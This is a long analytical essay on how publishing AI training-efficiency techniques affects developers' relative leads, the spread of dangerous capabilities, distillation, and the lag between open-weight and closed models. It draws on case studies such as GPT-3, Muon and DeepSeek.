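Plan A would do almost the reverse, publishing the methods and keeping the weights of advanced models secret. The AI Futures Project argues that weights are too easy to misuse, since removing a finished model's safeguards takes far less computing power than training a new model from public code. It also thinks outsiders can learn more about a model's hidden loyalties from its code and training data than from its weights, because researchers can't yet interpret weights very well. One commenter disagreed, saying he would rather have the weights if he had to audit a model today, because more of the existing techniques work on them. The group's author conceded that the public wouldn't see most of the training data under Plan A, which weakens the argument that outsiders could learn more from code and data.

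Seger and colleagues argue that the danger of releasing some highly capable models could outweigh the benefits, and that developers can spread control in other ways, such as giving the public a say in how they build and release AI. Open-model advocates can reply that a company or government could withdraw such arrangements in a crisis, when people would need them most, but couldn't take back a model that people had already downloaded. Seger and colleagues' objection to releasing models applies less directly to publishing a technique, because anyone who wants to misuse the technique still has to train a model.

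Krier worries that Plan A would move power from companies to the state, which has historically been more dangerous. The AI Futures Project replies that governments can already inspect data centres and block a company's products, and that publishing the research would let courts and citizens see when officials abused those powers. But Plan A would also give regulators a say over which research is allowed, so someone who mainly fears governments could reasonably prefer voluntary publication.

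Spreading AI more widely doesn't necessarily make it safer. One hope is that if many groups have similar systems, those systems will keep one another in check. But Bostrom points out that AIs built to the same design may share a flaw, and that openness makes this more likely because developers copy each other's code and algorithms instead of inventing their own.

Publishing methods also leaves computing power in the same hands. Since money buys chips, Bostrom expects influence over AI to follow existing wealth and political power more closely. But he thinks a single company or small group is more likely to make a critical algorithmic breakthrough than to control most of the world's computing power. If so, publication would make it harder for one group to dominate through a secret discovery.

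## The view that computing power decides who gains

The third view is that publishing an efficiency technique makes AI cheaper for everyone but does little to change who is ahead, because a developer with a hundred times as much computing power as a rival still has a hundred times as much after both adopt the technique.

Most of the argument comes from a model that Pilz and colleagues published at the AAAI conference on AI in 2025. They adapted it from Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020), who asked in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* what would happen if AI systems could learn from less data. Tucker and colleagues pointed out that large companies with a lot of data would not necessarily lose their advantage, because their own systems would improve as well. Those companies might even earn more from the improvement than small firms, because they have more customers.

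### Performance as a function of investment

In the model, a developer turns money into performance in two steps. The developer first spends i dollars on compute and gets b = f_h(i) operations, where f_h depends on the price and speed of chips. The developer then uses those operations to train an AI system with performance p = f_a(b) = f_a(f_h(i)), where f_a depends on the algorithms. The same investment buys more performance when cheaper chips improve f_h or efficiency techniques improve f_a.

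Performance rises with investment, and a new technique improves the performance a developer gets at every level of investment. As a result, a developer can reach a given level of performance with less investment (the access effect), and one who spends as much as before gets better performance (the performance effect).

The access effect can be very large. Pilz and colleagues cite an image classifier whose training cost fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021 because both chips and algorithms improved.

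They then imagine three developers of different sizes. The largest spends heavily to advance the frontier. The secondary developer, such as a small AI company, spends a moderate amount. The smallest is an individual or an academic group. An ability, X, appears once a model's performance passes a certain level, and at first nobody can afford to reach that level. As efficiency improves, the largest developer reaches it first, then the secondary one, and finally the smallest.

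In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, a summary of the model, Heim and Pilz describe a secondary developer that reaches dangerous ability X when the largest developer already has Y, which is more dangerous. In the model, all developers are on the same curve and performance rises with investment, so the largest developer reaches each new ability first. Developers therefore rank in the same order by performance as by spending, however efficient training becomes.

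Some dangerous abilities, however, may appear first in specialised models that need little compute. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of what the language model GPT-3 took. Pilz and colleagues warn that similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon. The largest developer may also fail to notice a dangerous ability in its own model if it tests the model badly.

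The basic model assumes that each developer's spending stays constant, that all of them have the same techniques, and that they can use only models they have trained themselves. In practice the largest developers have increased their spending much faster than the rest, which widens their lead. Open-weight releases narrow it by giving small developers models they could not have afforded to train.

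### What can change the leader's advantage

On some tasks, performance has a ceiling. Programs could already recognise handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so better techniques have added little since. The ceiling can also be practical. An app that only has to recognise a fixed set of spoken commands is no more useful with a model that understands rarer words. Once the leader reaches a ceiling, new techniques help only the developers below it, who then catch up.

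Diminishing returns can have a similar effect even without an obvious ceiling. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) work through a case in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*. Two developers start by spending $1,000 each on training. One goes on spending $1,000, while the other multiplies its spending by about 3.6 every year. Both benefit from cheaper chips and better algorithms. Their models' error in predicting text depends on effective compute C according to a standard scaling law:

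L = 1070 C^(−0.155) + 1.7

The first term shrinks as compute grows, but each further reduction takes more compute than the last. With these numbers, the big spender's advantage in prediction error peaks after a little over three years and then declines, although its advantage in compute keeps growing. With an older estimate of the returns to compute, it peaks after about ten years. The paper's real-world evidence is mixed. The best models available at a fixed, low price had been catching up with the best models overall, but a comparison by model size was inconclusive and, if anything, suggested a steady or widening gap.

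Whether the gap closes also depends on how one measures it. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) show in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that it always closes in the long run on a measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of questions a model answers correctly. On a measure without a limit, it closes only if the measure grows more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is extremely slow. (This second result assumes that the measure grows fairly regularly.)

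They also estimate that halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute, so a leader with a hundredfold advantage would make roughly half as many mistakes as a follower. If the follower's model gets 98% of single steps right and the leader's gets 99%, many users would hardly notice the difference. But if a task has many steps and one mistake ruins it, the follower's model has an even chance of completing a task of about 34 steps, and the leader's one of about 69. If both then cut their errors to a tenth, the same difference in compute produces an almost invisible gap on single steps, 99.8% against 99.9%, but a much larger gap in the length of task they can complete, about 346 steps against 693.

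A small advantage can also be worth a great deal in direct competition. Pilz and colleagues mention financial trading, where being slightly faster can bring in most of the profit, and lawsuits, where only one side wins. A leader might keep customers who have built its products into their work, even after it loses its technical advantage.

Unequal access to techniques can increase the leader's advantage. OpenAI published GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019, but almost none of this information for GPT-4 in 2023. When developers stop publishing, techniques spread mainly through leaks, independent discovery and employees who change jobs. The largest companies are also likely to discover more techniques because they can hire more researchers.

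In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tried to measure how much such private advantages matter. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, from 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They separated the effect of training compute from progress that all developers shared and from the advantages of particular companies. Among smaller models, some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as others. These advantages include better data and engineering as well as secret algorithms.

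Among the best models, however, compute mattered far more, explaining 80 to 90% of their performance. Over the period, shared progress multiplied effective compute by about 7.5, while the training compute of the top-scoring model grew nearly 5,000-fold. This is good evidence for the view that compute decides who leads, but it has two weaknesses. The compute figures for many closed models are outsiders' estimates, although the main result held when Mertens and colleagues left those models out. The study also excluded reasoning models, which use extra compute to work through a problem before they answer, so the result may not apply to today's leading systems.

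### An illustrative example

Suppose, hypothetically, that a follower has 1/100 of the leader's training compute and that both compute budgets grow fourfold a year. The follower needs a hundredfold increase in effective compute to reach the leader's present level. If published techniques multiply its effective compute by a further factor a each year, this takes ln 100 / ln(4a) years.

| Yearly gain from published techniques | Yearly growth in the follower's effective compute | Time to reach the leader's present level |
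|---|---|---|
| None | 4-fold | 3.3 years |
| 1.5-fold | 6-fold | 2.6 years |
| 3-fold | 12-fold | 1.9 years |

These rates are plausible for large developers. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that spending on compute was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, though these figures include the cost of both training and running models. A threefold yearly gain in efficiency is close to the 2.8-fold gain implied by Ho and colleagues' eight-month halving time. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimates a gain of about threefold a year for algorithms that make models cheaper to run. Gundlach estimates a lower rate in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, with algorithms improving about 1.6-fold a year if data and model size stay fixed.

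Other estimates are far higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at the models that reach an existing level of ability with the least compute so far. If the compute needed fell 60-fold a year, the follower in the example would need only about ten months. But that figure comes from the models' scores, so it can include the benefits of better data and distillation from stronger models. Epoch AI warns that different statistical assumptions could change some estimates of this kind by nearly a factor of ten. Most of the estimates also include secret techniques, so they probably overstate the contribution of publication alone.

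The leader keeps improving while the follower catches up to where the leader used to be. If both use techniques that add a factor of 3 a year, both multiply their effective compute by 12 each year, and the ratio of the leader's to the follower's stays at 100. If the leader keeps the techniques to itself, the ratio is 300 after one year and 900 after two.

But even with the ratio unchanged, the lead can become shorter in time. Without new techniques, the follower in this example is always 3.3 years behind the leader. If both grow twelvefold a year for long enough, the gap falls to 1.9 years. This weakens the compute view as an answer to Bostrom's argument, because a six-month safety test still takes six months when everyone's models are improving faster. Publication also brings the follower to the leader's present level about a year and a half sooner than secrecy would.

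Techniques matter even more to a follower who can't buy more compute. If training efficiency triples each year, in about 4.2 years such a follower could build what only the leader can build now. Without new techniques, it would never get there. Even with them, it would fall further behind the leader, whose compute budget is growing.

A safety-focused developer may also lose more by publishing if it doesn't have the most compute. Suppose it has a third as much compute as a less careful rival, but has a secret technique that triples its effective compute. The two are then level, but if the careful developer publishes, the rival regains its threefold lead. In the model of Pilz and colleagues, the developer with the most compute benefits most, and that developer may or may not be careful.

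### Do all developers gain by the same factor?

The argument so far assumes that each technique multiplies every developer's effective compute by the same factor. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) makes the same assumption in its main estimates of algorithmic progress. It models a model's general capability as rising in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. A scale-invariant technique raises the whole line by the same amount, while a scale-dependent one can make it steeper.

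The history of language models gives some idea of which kind has mattered most. Extending the trend that Ho and colleagues found in their data for 2012 to 2023 implies that better algorithms improved efficiency about 22,000-fold in roughly a decade. They called this a naive extrapolation, since they found no gain even half as large in their data, and warned that some techniques might work well only at certain scales.

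In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out where such a large gain could have come from. They ran ablation experiments on a small transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replacing one modern component at a time with an older one and measuring how much more compute the altered model needed to reach the same error.

Most of the effects were small. The modern way of encoding word positions gave a 1.44-fold gain, and a newer activation function, the formula that sets how strongly each unit in the network responds, gave a 1.17-fold gain. Moving and simplifying the steps that keep the network's internal numbers in a suitable range gave about 1.9-fold, and the AdamW optimiser gave about 1.7-fold over an older method. Together, the ablations accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Adding more small improvements wouldn't easily make up the difference,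 because combined gains are smaller than the product of the separate ones. Techniques whose gains the team could only estimate from other people's papers added less than another factor of ten.

The missing gain seems to have come mostly from techniques that work better at larger scales. When Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs of many sizes, the transformers' error fell faster as compute increased. They extended both curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023, and estimated that switching from LSTMs to early transformers gave a gain of a factor of 352 at that scale. The Chinchilla correction to the split between data and model size gave a further factor of 3.7, and all the other changes they counted gave a combined factor of 2.6.

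These factors multiply to roughly 3,400, close to the paper's total of 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, the usual way to compare factors that multiply, the transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for 88% of the reconstructed gain. The 22,000-fold estimate is still about 6.5 times the total. Better data, other techniques outside the study, or errors in either estimate might explain some of the difference.

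A developer with little compute would have gained much less. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same techniques might have given only about a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law would give over ten years.

The fitted curves also show how publishing a technique could help a smaller developer and still leave it further behind. The transformer's error scales as compute to the power of −0.093, and the LSTM's as compute to the power of −0.067. Suppose two developers switch from LSTMs to transformers, and one has 100 times as much compute as the other. Each developer's effective compute is the amount an LSTM would need to match its transformer's error. The switch multiplies effective compute by a factor about six times as large for the bigger developer (100^(0.093/0.067 − 1)), so the hundredfold difference in compute becomes a difference of about 600-fold in effective compute.

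This calculation extrapolates very far beyond the experiments. The largest models tested had fewer than 30 million parameters, while leading developers in 2023 were training models thousands of times as large. By the usual rule of thumb, the biggest transformer tested took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train, and the 2023 estimate is for a training run about 65,000 times as large. When the team made the difference between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Another way of making the same adjustment gave a range from 17-fold to more than 2 million-fold. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain in each case, so the general pattern is more believable than any of the large numbers.

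There are other reasons for caution. Researchers have spent years learning to train transformers well, and a similar effort might have found better settings for large LSTMs. The experiments did not cover reinforcement learning or differences between datasets. One group at MIT produced much of the research on this subject, including the papers by Fogelson and colleagues and Mertens and colleagues, so their results aren't fully independent.

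The finding only partly supports this view, because most of the smaller changes gave about the same proportional gain at every scale. When Gundlach and colleagues replaced four post-2017 components together with older ones, the resulting transformer improved with compute at almost the same rate as the modern one. The modern version was about 1.3 times as efficient, and that advantage hardly grew with scale. If most newly published techniques are refinements of this sort, they help every developer by about the same factor and leave the ratio between developers' effective compute unchanged.

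But a few newer techniques may also depend on scale. Forethought cites two papers on mixture-of-experts models, which Gundlach and colleagues had counted as a constant gain of 2. One estimated a gain of 7 at 10²² FLOP and the other a gain of 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP, and both found that the gain increased with compute. Filtering the training data may instead become less useful as compute increases. In a study Forethought describes, filtering helped models with little compute, but with enough compute it was better not to filter at all. A published filtering method could therefore help small developers more than the leaders.

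Scale also affects who can recognise a good technique. A scale-dependent technique may look unimpressive in a small experiment, so a developer without much compute could try it and give up. That developer could learn from a publication that the technique works, but it would lack the compute to get most of the benefit. A rich follower could use the technique at full scale straight away.

Future techniques may not favour large developers as much as past ones did. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have found so many techniques suited to large training runs because computing budgets were growing quickly. If compute became scarce for a long time, they might look harder for methods that improve small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Publishing those methods could narrow large developers' advantage.

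### Relative lead and absolute danger

Publishing a technique can increase the number of developers able to build something dangerous, even if it leaves their relative positions unchanged. Suppose training a model with a dangerous ability takes 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP of effective compute. One developer can use 10²⁶ FLOP, five can use 3 × 10²⁵ each and thirty can use 10²⁵ each, so only the largest can train such a model. If everyone adopts a technique that doubles effective compute, the largest developer keeps the same relative advantage, but six developers can now train the model. If the technique multiplies effective compute by five, all thirty-six can.

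If each developer independently had a 5% chance of going ahead without adequate safeguards, the chance that at least one would do so would rise from 5% with one developer to about 26% with six and 84% with thirty-six. The compute view is therefore a much weaker reply to Bostrom's concern about a larger pool of developers than to his concern about a challenger overtaking the leader.

The results of Mertens and colleagues show that techniques can have a modest effect on who leads and a much larger one on who can reach a given level of performance. Compute explained most of the performance at the frontier, but the compute needed to reach a low score on MMLU-Pro (15% after a correction for guessing) fell about 50-fold among the major developers in a little over two years. When they included small developers, it fell nearly 8,000-fold. Shared progress was only part of the reason, since some developers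 and individual models were also unusually efficient. Because the score was so low, these results are not evidence that the compute needed for dangerous abilities is falling equally fast.

Some kinds of harm become possible once a model reaches a fixed level of capability. Fogelson and colleagues give the examples of automating a phishing campaign and guiding a novice through key steps in making a biological or chemical weapon. Once a model can do such a task reliably, a better model may not add much to the danger. Developers with small, fixed budgets would eventually reach the same level as long as chips and shared techniques kept improving. If the leading companies kept their discoveries secret, these developers would take longer, but they would still reach it unless shared progress stopped completely.

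Other dangers, such as an attacker exploiting a software flaw before someone fixes it, depend more on the relative strength of attacker and defender. In those cases a defender with a better model may be able to limit the damage. Pilz and colleagues think the leaders' advantage could help, but doubt it would always be enough, especially in biology, where attack may be much easier than defence.

They conclude that governments should watch the largest developers most closely, because those developers will usually be the first to train a model with a new dangerous ability. The time before others can do the same is a chance to warn people and prepare, and faster progress in efficiency shortens it. If nobody can control the model, it may not be enough for the leader to recognise the danger and decide not to use it. As training becomes cheaper, more developers will be able to build a similar model,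 and each will have to make the same decision.

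## Would the technique have spread anyway

If a rival would have found a technique on its own three months later, publishing it saves that rival three months and little more. The effect of publishing therefore depends on how else the technique could have spread and how long that would have taken.

### How techniques travel

Papers and code are the most direct way for a technique to spread, but engineers also take what they know to new employers, and researchers at rival companies talk to one another. Other developers may invent the technique independently. An open-weight release reveals a model's architecture, because running the model requires knowing how its parts fit together, but it reveals much less about the optimiser, the data or the training recipe. Distillation passes on some of what a model can do without revealing how its developer trained it.

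Withholding a paper and its code leaves all the other channels open. It may not even prevent copying, because rivals can learn a lot from seeing that something works. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon achieved after the first one did. When DeepMind showed that AlphaFold 2 could predict the shapes of proteins, outsiders knew only the outline of its architecture. Within seven months, a small academic team had built RoseTTAFold, which scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other companies produced their own within months. According to word of mouth cited in the essay, Anthropic had reproduced the approach about two weeks after OpenAI announced it.

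Job moves don't reliably favour developers who are behind. Researchers have left OpenAI for smaller companies such as Mistral, but the richest companies also hire from everyone else. According to the same essay, junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for purchasing power.

Developers also need time to put a technique to use after they learn it. A developer who understood a rival's new method on the day it came out might still need three months for a new training run, and the rival would keep improving in the meantime.

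### Copying GPT-3

OpenAI described GPT-3 in a paper in May 2020 but did not release the model's weights. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier's 2022 set of case studies for Rethink Priorities, examines what happened next and covers GPT-3 and eight similar models.

DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months after GPT-3 was published. But the first successful attempt to copy GPT-3 itself, Meta's OPT-175B, took 23 months. Cottier was 85% confident that every publicly known GPT-3-like model built in those two years had involved a company that worked on machine learning and had more than $10 million.

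The main obstacle to copying GPT-3 was getting enough compute, followed by finding engineers who knew how to train such a large model. Ideas were a minor obstacle because most were already public. Cottier estimated that GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million and that the whole project, including failed runs and experiments, used $49 million of compute. Meta's copy cost about $1.7 million for the final run and $6 million in all. Much of the saving came from newer chips. Following the Chinchilla rule would have cut the cost of a GPT-3 equivalent by a further factor of about three.

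Cottier also estimated that without the papers on GPT-3 and the scaling laws behind it, another developer would have made the same discovery in about six months, with a 90% range of 1 to 18 months. If OpenAI had released its training code as well, he estimated, Meta would have finished about two weeks sooner, and EleutherAI, a volunteer group that managed only a much smaller model, would have saved about two months. This fits Shevlane and Dafoe's view that code helps weaker teams more than strong ones.

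DeepMind and Google gained most from the idea itself. They already had the chips, data and engineers, and lacked only the knowledge of how useful such a large model would be. In his email to Musk, Sutskever worried about someone unscrupulous in the same position, with plenty of hardware.

The case studies also suggest that short delays can help. Cottier estimated that OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper four months later than it could have, and DeepMind held back its paper on Gopher for nine months. He thought both delays had probably slowed the spread of such models significantly, although he didn't work out by how much.

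All of these figures are one researcher's judgements, and their ranges are wide. Cottier later accepted, in reply to a comment, that OPT-175B was a doubtful example of a successful copy. If it doesn't count, copying GPT-3 took longer than 23 months. The history also dates from a time when few people had trained a large language model, so a lack of engineering skill is probably a smaller obstacle now.

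### The cost of inventing a technique

A technique that takes little compute to discover is less likely to stay secret for long. Barnett estimated how much compute went into the experiments behind each of the 36 techniques he traced for Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Half of the techniques could have been developed with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, or on no more than eight H100 chips.

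The experiments behind some of the most important techniques were extremely cheap. Those in the original transformer paper used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. At the chip speed and price assumed earlier ($2 an hour), that would take one chip about 28 hours and cost less than $60. The experiments for FlashAttention, a faster way of doing one of the transformer's main calculations, used about 15 times as much compute, which would cost roughly $860.

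A quarter of the techniques needed almost no training runs, because they do the same mathematics more efficiently, so researchers only had to check that they ran faster. But some of these needed many chips at once. ZeRO, a method of dividing a model's training among chips, used a negligible number of operations but hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

Barnett concludes that American export controls are unlikely to slow the discovery of algorithms in rival countries, which probably have enough hardware for it already. If so, a safety-focused developer that keeps a technique secret can expect capable rivals to find it, or something similar, without help.

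But these costs cover only successful experiments that somebody wrote up. If only one idea in fifty is any good and each costs the same to test, finding the good one costs fifty times as much as confirming it. A paper saves other developers the search as well as the final experiment. Many of the original papers also tested their techniques only on small models, leaving others to show that the techniques worked on large ones.

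Rediscovery is also getting more expensive. Barnett found that the compute used to develop a technique was growing about 2.5-fold a year, excluding techniques that needed almost none. If that continues, the typical technique in 2028 will take about 10²⁴ FLOP, which would cost about $1.4 million at the same price per chip. That is still little for a large company but far too much for most academic groups. His figures also exclude the reinforcement-learning recipes and the unpublished work of closed laboratories, which may be more expensive to reproduce.

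### From Muon to Kimi

The optimiser Muon came from Keller Jordan, then an independent researcher with no model to sell. In October 2024 he used it in a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and it made training about 1.35 times as fast as the previous record. That December he and his collaborators explained the method in a blog post and provided the code.

Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, tested Muon at a larger scale. In *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (February 2025), Liu, Su and colleagues found that it needed two changes to work well on larger models. One was weight decay, which keeps pulling the model's parameters towards zero so that they don't grow too large. The other was a correction to the size of the adjustments in different parts of the model. With these changes, Muon was about twice as efficient as AdamW.

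In July 2025 Moonshot released Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters. By then the company had found another problem with Muon: some numbers inside the model could grow until training became unstable. Its solution, MuonClip, scales down the parameters responsible when this happens. According to the Kimi K2 technical report (2025), Moonshot then trained the model on 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jumps in error. Muon had gone from a hobbyist contest to one of the largest open-weight models in nine months, and DeepSeek used it to train its V4 models the following year.

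Moonshot would probably have developed the technique eventually without Jordan's post. The post discusses a 2022 academic paper with a closely related method, and one person could afford the early experiments. But the 2022 paper had been public for two years without leading to anything like Kimi K2. Jordan showed that the idea was worth trying on language models, and Moonshot made it work at scale. DeepSeek could have afforded to do the scaling work itself, so Moonshot's paper probably saved it months of experiments and some uncertainty about whether they would work.

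No leading laboratory could have prevented any of this by withholding its own research.

### DeepSeek's methods

DeepSeek's techniques spread in much the same way. While a language model writes, it has to store information about all the earlier text, which takes a lot of memory. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention compresses this information. *DeepSeek-V2* (May 2024) reports that this reduced the memory needed by 93% and, together with the model's mixture-of-experts design, cut training costs by 42.5% compared with the company's previous large model.

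*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (December 2024) described how to do most of a large model's training arithmetic with 8-bit numbers. The final training run took about 2.8 million chip-hours, or $5.6 million at $2 per chip-hour. These figures exclude earlier research and experiments. Seven months later, Kimi K2 used the same compressed attention as V3 and a very similar overall architecture.

In September 2025 DeepSeek released a model with sparse attention, which reduces computation by using only the most relevant parts of a long text. The Chinese company Z.ai used the technique in GLM-5, released in February 2026. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that Z.ai modified it for the next version, GLM-5.2, to reduce computation further, which made much longer inputs practical.

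DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, is a different case because OpenAI had already shown what its own reasoning model, o1, could do in September 2024, without explaining how it trained the model. Four months later, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) described a working method. The model writes a group of answers to each problem, an automatic check scores them, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like those that scored above the group's average. Comparing the answers with one another saves the developer from training a second large model to judge them. This training raised an early version's accuracy on a mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71%.

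DeepSeek had already published the core of this method, called GRPO, in early 2024. R1 then showed how much the method could achieve. OpenAI's secrecy lasted only until a capable competitor worked out a similar approach and chose to publish it. A technique that ten developers could rediscover will probably become public if even one of them prefers to publish.

### Who publishes and who adopts

In these examples, the methods came from an independent researcher and from companies behind the frontier, and most known adopters were other companies that release open weights. This differs from the situation people often imagine when debating publication, in which a careful leader decides whether to give its methods to less careful followers. The leading closed laboratories already publish few of their training methods, so the spread of new techniques depends heavily on people they don't control.

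Epoch AI points out that the big laboratories still follow the academic literature and can copy smaller competitors as easily as those competitors can copy them. But the big laboratories rarely say what they have adopted. So a published technique may help closed developers as much as open ones, even though only the open developers' gains are visible.

Companies behind the frontier also have reasons to try risky ideas. Those with little compute need the savings, and they lose less if an unfamiliar method fails because they spend far less on each training run. But Epoch AI thinks the largest companies have probably been the better inventors overall, since OpenAI and Google developed the transformer-based language model, scaling laws and reasoning models.

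Developers could also stop publishing their techniques. Their positions on openness change. Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek's success, while Alibaba keeps its best models closed and Meta has moved away from openness and partly back. A company can also release a model's weights but say little about how it trained the model, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.2. If the main open-weight developers stopped explaining their training methods, one closed laboratory's decision to publish or withhold a technique would matter much more than it does now.

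### Distillation

A developer can also benefit from a secret technique without learning what it is. If a company uses a better training method to build a better model and then sells access to that model, competitors can train their own models on its answers and gain some of the ability the method produced.

DeepSeek demonstrated this with its own models. It used R1 to write about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens, and trained several smaller models on them. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition, compared with R1's 79.8%. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9%, so the method works less well as the model being trained gets smaller.

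Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, a practice known as distillation. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have collected around 100 billion tokens this way, far more than DeepSeek used for its small models. It thinks distillation can give a developer the same broad abilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. That makes distillation a more promising way for poorer developers to keep up than copying techniques or inventing their own. The evidence is thin, since the savings vary greatly between tests and distilled models may do worse on tasks they weren't trained for. Learning to reason well across many kinds of task also seems to require large-scale reinforcement learning, which a developer has to do for itself.

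In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distillation on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), Reuters quoted an unnamed American official as saying Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several.

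Moonshot has depended on overseas data centres for access to Nvidia chips that it can't import. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), in The Business Times, cites unnamed sources who say the company expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses that access entirely.

This would greatly affect its lag. Suppose the leaders improve steadily and each Moonshot model is two months behind at release. If Moonshot released a model every six months, its lag would grow to eight months before the next release and average five. With yearly releases, the lag would grow to fourteen months and average eight. Moonshot has an interest in how governments see the chip rules, so its forecast may not be neutral. But the forecast suggests that a company with excellent techniques, including some of the best-known published ones,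 still sees compute as a serious constraint, as Cottier found for the developers who tried to copy GPT-3.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Several groups measure the release lag and get different answers. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compares the day an open-weight model's weights became public with the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on an index designed to compare models from different years.

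By this measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November 2026, and Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind on 1 December. Earlier releases show no steady trend. Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Kimi K3 was 95. The lag also grows between releases. No open-weight model had overtaken Kimi K3.1 Pro by 3 December, when it was 93 days behind.

Epoch AI uses its own index, which combines many tests, and averages the lag over time instead of looking only at release days. It found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026. Its October 2025 estimate was three months.

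The lag between open and closed models can shorten even if the difference in their abilities stays the same. Mozilla measures the length of task that a model can complete by how long the task would take a person. It found that the best closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open ones could, and that the closed models' task length was doubling every 5.5 months. The lag is the time closed models take to improve by a factor of 1.74, which is 5.5 × log₂ 1.74, or about 4.4 months. If their task length doubled every three months instead, the same difference in ability would be a lag of only 2.4 months.

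The lag on cyber tasks may be longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 estimate of 6 to 7 months, based on GLM-5.3. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, gives a range of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released in most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. In a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older.

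CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, found the opposite pattern for the same model. It judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to a closed model from December 2025, and similar on cyber tasks to one from February 2026. The measured gap evidently depends about as much on the choice of tests as on the kind of ability being tested.

| Measure | Lag |
|---|---|
| General index, Kimi K3.1 Pro at release (Raschka) | 64 days |
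| General index, Amazon Ergo at release (Raschka) | 175 days |
| General index, average from January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| Length of task (Mozilla) | 4.4 months |
| General ability, GLM-5.2 (CAISI) | about 6 months |
| Cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 (CAISI) | about 4 months |
| Cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro (AISI) | 4 to 7 months |
| Cyber tasks, GLM-5.3 (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months |

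Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. This comparison covers a longer period and includes closed models from both countries, so the gap shouldn't be read as a release lag.

Averages can also hide a cycle. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agents. In each, a closed laboratory jumped ahead and others worked out what it had done. By the paper's measure, open models have caught up with the first closed model of each new era in half the time they took in the era before. Three eras are very few from which to predict the next.

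### Why a lag doesn't measure the effect of publication

Followers can also shorten their lag by buying more chips, distilling better models, or inventing good methods of their own, so a four-month lag doesn't show that published techniques let them catch up in four months. The lag also depends on release dates, because a closed laboratory may use a model privately for months before releasing it, and an open-weight developer may wait before publishing its weights.

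Even a single company's gains are hard to explain. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Z.ai attributed all of GLM-5.3's improvement over GLM-5.2 to post-training, the stages after a model has learned to predict text. The two models share the same base, so better methods for that earlier stage can't explain the difference. More compute, better data, distillation or a published reinforcement-learning recipe could each explain it.

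Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and speculatively guesses that o1 took ten times as much. R1 was 130 days behind o1 by Raschka's measure. If efficiency ordinarily improves threefold a year, 130 days of progress would reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 1.5, leaving a factor of roughly 7 to explain. DeepSeek's own inventions may explain much of that, but the guess about o1 may also be wrong, or the tests may have overstated R1's ability.

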